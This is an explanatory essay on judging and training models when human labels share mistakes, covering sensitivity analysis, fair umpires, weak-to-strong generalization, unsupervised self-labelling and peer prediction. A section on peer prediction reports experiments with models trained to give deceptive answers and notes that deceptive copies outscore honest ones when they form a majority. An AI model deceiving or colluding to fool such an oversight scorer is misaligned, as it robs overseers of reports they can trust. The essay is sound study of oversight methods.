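In a sensitivity analysis, a researcher calculates how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the earlier example, a model flags 22% of comments by one party's supporters and 26% of those by another's. If 80% of each group's comments are harmless, a difference of 5 percentage points in how often the model wrongly flags harmless comments would explain the whole gap. A researcher who thinks a 5-point difference is plausible, as it might well be if the groups write in different dialects, shouldn't claim that one party's supporters are more toxic.

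This doesn't give her the true labels, and someone still has to decide what counts as plausible. Its advantage is that readers can see exactly what they disagree with. It also doesn't rely on the same text-by-text ambiguity ratings, which is why Nakamura and colleagues expect their own bounds to be more informative.

### How medicine compares a new test with a worse one

Doctors face the same problem when a new diagnostic test may be better than the standard one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection. The standard test finds 80 of them and never gives a false alarm. The new test finds 98, including 19 of the 20 that the standard test missed, and gives 9 false alarms. Scored against the standard test, it appears to give 28 false alarms, because the 19 infections that only the new test found are counted as mistakes.

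One possible fix, called discrepant analysis, is to run a third test on the patients for whom the first two disagree, and to change the reference wherever the third test supports the new test. Its well-known flaw is that it can only raise the new test's score, because nobody rechecks patients on whom both tests were wrong. In the example, one infected patient tested negative on both and would stay in the "healthy" group.

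Medical statisticians also use hidden-variable models like Dawid and Skene's to combine several imperfect tests, but if the tests share an error, the hidden variable can reflect that error instead of the disease.

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (2008), recommend settling disagreements between a new test and the reference standard with a "fair umpire", such as how the illness develops or whether the patient responds to treatment. The umpire can sometimes be wrong, but it shouldn't favour either test.

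The idea works well for comparing two models. When they give a comment the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so which model is more accurate depends only on the comments where they differ. Those comments show which model is better and by how much, but not how accurate either is, for the same reason that discrepant analysis fails. In the shared-cue example, the word-flagging model and the 80% model differ on 44% of comments, and the 80% model is right on 73% of those.

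An umpire who is always right would therefore side with the better model on about 36 of 50 such comments. If the two models were equally good, she would side with that model at least this often only about 0.1% of the time. If she is right 80% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to swearing, she would still side with the better model on about 32 of the 50, but she would need to check more comments to be confident that it is better.

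An ordinary crowd annotator would side with the word-flagging model on 45 of the 50. She might be as conscientious as the umpire and agree with more of her colleagues. So a researcher choosing an umpire should care more about whether that person could be relying on the same cue as one of the models than about general accuracy or agreement with other annotators.

### What each remedy needs from outside the labels

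The table ranks the remedies by how much protection they give against an error that the annotators share, starting with the most.

| Remedy | What it needs from outside the labels | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | A fact that someone can observe later or look up | Tasks where there is no such fact |
| A fair umpire on disagreements | A judge who doesn't rely on either side's cue | Mistakes that both models make |
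| Paired versions of the same text | Knowledge that the versions mean the same | Biases that nobody thought to test |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible limit on how wrong the labels are | Errors beyond that limit |
| Ambiguity-aware bounds | A judgement about which texts are ambiguous | Clear-looking texts that everyone misreads |
| Correction with human labels | Human labels that are right on average | Any consistent error in those labels |
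| Xu and colleagues' limits | An assumption that the model doesn't mostly repeat the majority's mistakes | Models that share the annotators' cue |
| Replacement tests | Nothing | Any error that most annotators share |

Outcomes are the first standard to test a model against because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the text. A platform that defines a toxic comment as one that makes people leave a discussion can count how many leave. But an outcome may measure something slightly different from the quality being labeled, since people also leave discussions because they are bored.

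Better-informed judges come next, and they are probably the best option for most codebook tasks. For dialect, these could be fluent speakers, and for coded insults, people who study the groups that use them. A few dozen of their labels, on comments chosen because the models disagree, can settle questions that thousands of ordinary labels can't. Using these judges can also raise other methods' positions in the table. For example, prediction-powered inference is much safer when they label the small sample.

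The methods that rest mainly on assumptions differ in how visible the assumption is. A sensitivity analysis shows the reader its assumption. Xu and colleagues also state theirs clearly, but a later user who reports only that a model is "certified superhuman" would hide it. The certificate is least trustworthy for models trained on the same kind of labels.

This ranking applies when annotators can share the same errors. If the true label is the average opinion of a population, a random sample of that population is the best available authority, and an expert's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. In that case, prediction-powered inference estimates the right quantity, and passing a replacement test counts in a model's favour. For one person's own preference, the best check is to ask that person again, preferably after they have had time to look carefully.

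## Can a model be trained when human labels are the weaker source?

Reidsma and Carletta's experiments suggested that a model can learn well from flawed labels if the mistakes don't follow a pattern. Suppose a large set of comments has labels that are right 60% of the time, with the mistakes falling at random. Then 60% of the demeaning comments are labeled "toxic", and so are 40% of the others. The model can't predict which labels will be wrong, so it matches them most often by calling all the demeaning comments toxic and none of the others. With enough examples, the random mistakes cancel out as they would in a large vote, and the model can be right nearly every time.

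In the second set, the labels follow the swearing cue, which is also right 60% of the time, so the model matches them best by flagging swear words. More examples make it better at this, but it is never right more than 60% of the time.

Modern language models, though, have already learned a lot about rudeness from pretraining, so they might learn what the annotators were trying to do without copying some of their mistakes.

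### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human annotators:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It makes mistakes because it is weak.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well the student could have done.

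The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the largest student and smallest teacher, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

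The results were much worse for reward models, which learn to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer and are then used to train the chatbot. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This was the most subjective kind of task in the study, and its correct labels were people's own preferences, so the experiment couldn't show whether a student can judge answers better than people do.

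Students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, they often improved at first and then got worse as they picked these up, so stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer in this position doesn't have.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while holding the teacher's accuracy fixed. In one experiment, the teacher and student were simple classifiers that used features from the same language model. The teacher could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more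 accurate than its labels.

In another test, they put the wrong labels on the longest examples. Length is a simple cue, like swearing, and students learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model. The most extreme version added the teacher's answer to every question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

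Human mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, apparently because a small model's errors are odd and hard to predict. Human errors are common in the text that language models learn from. A capable model probably has a good idea of how a hurried annotator reacts to a swear word, and training on that annotator's labels could teach it to predict her reactions. Burns and colleagues list this difference in how easily errors are copied among the main ways their experiments differ from the problem they care about.

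Later work has mostly tried to limit how much the student copies the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting numerical values can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also warns against training the student for too long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak teachers and adjusts the weight given to each during training. This could help if the teachers make different mistakes, but not if they all follow the same cue. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses finding out whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly.

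*Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's internal activity to try to learn which of its labels to trust. This is possible when the teacher is a neural network, but a requester has no comparable data for a crowd worker.

### Labels that predict one another

If a strong model already knows the task, another option is to ignore the human labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label its own training examples with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

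U = α × Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the weight on predictability. The first term is high when the model can confidently predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all reflect one concept. The second term uses simple rules. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and if answer A is better than B, then B can't be better than A.

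Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random. Eight is often enough.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the combinations that remove the contradiction and keep the one that scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on. This helps the search escape from a poor set of early labels.

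The search can change labels it has already assigned, and in a test on one dataset, starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. The rules against contradictions matter more on some tasks than others. When the researchers removed them on a preference task, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

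The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on different labels, averaged over three runs.

| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Is a maths solution right? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
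| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

The first two results are impressive because the method came within about a point of training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues say they were sceptical at first. They repeated the experiment with the labels removed from the data file, and one of them reproduced the findings separately with a different model and codebase.

The Alpaca preference result is the direct comparison with crowd workers. Wen and colleagues say that ICM "substantially outperforms" training on human labels, but the difference is 2.5 points, and better human labels were available. Each training pair had one person's label, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. So a model trained on its own labels predicted a group's preference slightly better than one trained on labels from single annotators. Training on majority labels might have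 closed the gap. Since the group's vote defined the right answer, the result can't show that the model judged helpfulness better than the group.

To check whether the models were simply good at ignoring noise, Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. The random errors did more harm. They averaged out less than they would in a larger set, because the labels were examples in the model's prompt, which has room for perhaps 160 of them. ICM's mistakes also come from the model itself, and training it on errors it would have made anyway probably does little further damage, though it won't correct them.

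### Guessing an author's gender

The blog task is the clearest case of a model beating people, because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Each item paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task was to say which the man had written.

Wen and colleagues hired five annotators through Upwork, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. They labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8% accuracy and 100 test pairs with 60% accuracy. ICM reached about 80%, nearly the same as training on the correct answers. Prompting a model with the human labels did not bring out this ability.

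The paper also describes the human labels as having "perfect consistency", but doesn't define the phrase. It most likely means that the labels never broke the rule stated just before it, that "A rather than B" contradicts "B rather than A". A person could follow that rule perfectly while guessing. The paper doesn't report how often the five annotators agreed, so the phrase doesn't show that they all gave the same wrong answers.

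The annotators do seem to have disagreed sometimes. Five annotators labelling 48 pairs produce 240 labels, and 129 correct out of 240 gives 53.8%, while no whole number out of 48 does. The figures therefore appear to be the average accuracy of individual labels. If the annotators had agreed on every pair, that average would have been a whole number out of 48.

This also means a majority vote might have done better than 60%. If five annotators are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 68% of the time. That is still well below 80%, so the model's advantage looks real, but it would be smaller than the published comparison suggests. We can't tell how much of the annotators' error was shared.

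### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM in a setting much closer to a commercial product. They used a version that labels examples in batches, with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and the description "more helpful, harmless, and honest", to create preference labels for 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score highly.

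The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better in those last two areas, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the scores. It could share biases with the Claude model that labelled the training data, such as favouring a certain style of answer, which would inflate the scores of the assistant trained on those labels. The result shows that the method can produce a working assistant, but it is weaker evidence that people would find the two equally good.

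When the reward models themselves were tested, the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs was more accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM. On two difficult sets, one of chats and one of mathematics, it was right 66% of the time, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. Training Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 ICM labels beat training it on 512 human labels by 6%. So good human labels were apparently not yet the weaker source for a model of that strength, at least when there were thousands of them.

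ICM fails completely when the model can't know what people want. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and treated that one as better. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The model doesn't predict many real preferences, such as a dislike of gushing praise. Making its labels more coherent won't correct these errors. A few hundred labels from ordinary annotators would contain information that the model lacks, even if some of the annotators were careless.

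### Scoring models by peer prediction

The peer prediction scheme for language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* handles long written answers. For each question, the method takes one model's answer as the source and another's as the target. A separate scoring model estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns

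log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the source scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses the same amount. Each model serves as both source and target for every other model, and its scores are summed. The scorer also sees both models' answers to three earlier questions, to show how the two usually relate.

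The scorer doesn't have to be able to answer the question. In the main training experiment, it had 135 million parameters, while the models it scored had 8 billion. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

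The paper's most surprising claim is that peer prediction resists deception better as the gap in ability widens. It worked well with size gaps of more than 100 times, while model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers explain this by comparing it to a courtroom, where a juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on informants than one who can. Honest informants therefore help that juror more and lying ones do more damage, which widens the difference between their scores and makes the liar easier to spot.

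That explanation is plausible, but the detailed results don't fully fit it. One table shows how often an honest answer outscored a deceptive one from the same model, so guessing would give about 50%. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer got 80% right, a 3-billion one got 44%, and a 7-billion one got 74% (all of these were Qwen2.5 models). The 7-billion-parameter scorer got 81% right when a much smaller model wrote the answers. The choice of scorer clearly matters, and the size gap doesn't fully predict which will work. The researchers suggest testing candidate scorers on a small set of questions with known answers.

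A method that resists deception also doesn't necessarily reward correct answers. Across 123 scientific and technical subject areas, average peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.33 in other areas, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The study used only questions with known answers, so it didn't cover toxicity or taste, but its weakest results came from the areas that seem closest to them.

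### When a coherent answer is wrong

Both methods face the same objection as paying annotators for agreement. Labels or answers can fit together well because they share an error.

Suppose ICM is labelling 1,000 comments for toxicity. If the labels follow the true definition, the model can infer each one from the others with probability 0.9, because some comments are hard to judge. If the labels only record whether a comment contains a swear word, it can infer each one with probability 0.99. The first set scores 1,000 × ln 0.9 = −105 on predictability and the second scores 1,000 × ln 0.99 = −10. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the swear-word labels score higher overall. The wording of the task gives the true definition some advantage at the start, since the model has learned what "toxic" means, but the score doesn't guarantee that this will be enough.

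Wen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from Farquhar and others, who argued in 2023 that unsupervised methods often fail to find a model's knowledge because many other prominent features also satisfy the rules of logical consistency. Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability deals with this problem. It does rule out labels that are merely free of contradictions, and their benchmark results are good evidence that truth is often the easiest pattern for a model to find. But labels that follow some other prominent cue can also be highly predictable.

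*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that datasets may contain features that people can't detect but that are more prominent to a model than truth. It builds test sets with such features, including maths problems with an added cue. The datasets on which ICM succeeded weren't designed to contain them.

Wen and colleagues also reply that people would stay involved by writing the principles that the assistant should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended. This is sensible, but it again requires people who can recognise a misinterpretation.

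The objection to peer prediction is clearest when the models give only a label. Suppose the other models behave like the annotators in the shared-cue example, following the swearing cue 90% of the time, and the scorer estimates every probability correctly. A source that also follows the cue 90% of the time earns an average of 0.222 for helping to predict another model's label, while a source that is always right earns 0.013.

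The researchers respond that a model with more information can help the scorer predict the outputs of models with less, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. In the example, an always-right model could write that the comment contains a swear word but doesn't demean anyone. The scorer could then predict that most of the other models will label it toxic, and the source would score 0.368.

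This is a good reply for long answers, and the answers in the study were typically several hundred words long. But an answer that mentions the swear word and wrongly concludes that the comment is toxic would also score 0.368. Once the scorer has been given the swear word, whether the comment is actually toxic doesn't help it predict the other models' labels. So explaining the answer can remove the penalty for being right, but it doesn't add a reward.

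The researchers also considered whether the method merely favours answers that resemble the majority's. They repeated the deception tests with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and found similar trends. But in another test, with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the deceptive copies scored higher whenever they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller scorer, honest answers usually scored higher, but the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The researchers treat collusion as an unsolved problem. Models that share an error can also all be wrong without colluding, even if each reports its honest answer.

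### Do capable models make the same mistakes?

How much this matters depends on how often models are wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this for 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure, κ, corrects for chance agreement as alpha does, but it defines chance as the agreement expected if the two models kept their accuracies and their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 41% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, κ is (0.60 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) = 0.32.

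Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

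More recent studies of particular tasks point the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The gap is large, though the human range comes from earlier research, presumably on different questions, and a surprising event will make any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction.

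Some of the overlap may come from wrong answer keys. If two models correctly answer a question that has the wrong answer recorded, they appear to have made the same mistake. If 3% of a test's recorded answers are wrong, those questions could account for at most 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 60% for a model that scores 95%. The tests that Goel and colleagues used were still hard for the models of the time, so wrong keys probably explain little of their trend. The problem, which also affects human gold labels, will matter more for newer models.

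These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often models share mistakes about toxicity or humour. The correlated errors on social norms and the common bias against African American English suggest that models share mistakes on those tasks too. Using models from several companies is therefore a sensible precaution for peer prediction, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Checking ICM's labels with another company's model has the same weakness.

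Goel and colleagues also found a reason to keep using weaker labels. They repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and students gained more when their mistakes differed more from their teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. They point out that this doesn't prove the difference in mistakes caused the gain.

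| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the teacher got right | 89.2% |

The last row is higher than the one above it because the teacher was right about some examples that the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Human labels could improve a model's results in the same way, as people's ratings did for social norms. If annotators are right 60% of the time overall but mostly right where the model is wrong, discarding their labels would be a mistake.

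It is hard to know when to believe the human labels. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, students learned what their teachers knew about the training examples but often went back to their own earlier answers on new ones. Training on all the human labels risks teaching the model the annotators' shared mistakes, and using only the model's labels preserves the mistakes it already makes. Trusted labels for some of the examples where the model and the annotators disagree would help here too, by showing which kinds of example each usually gets right.
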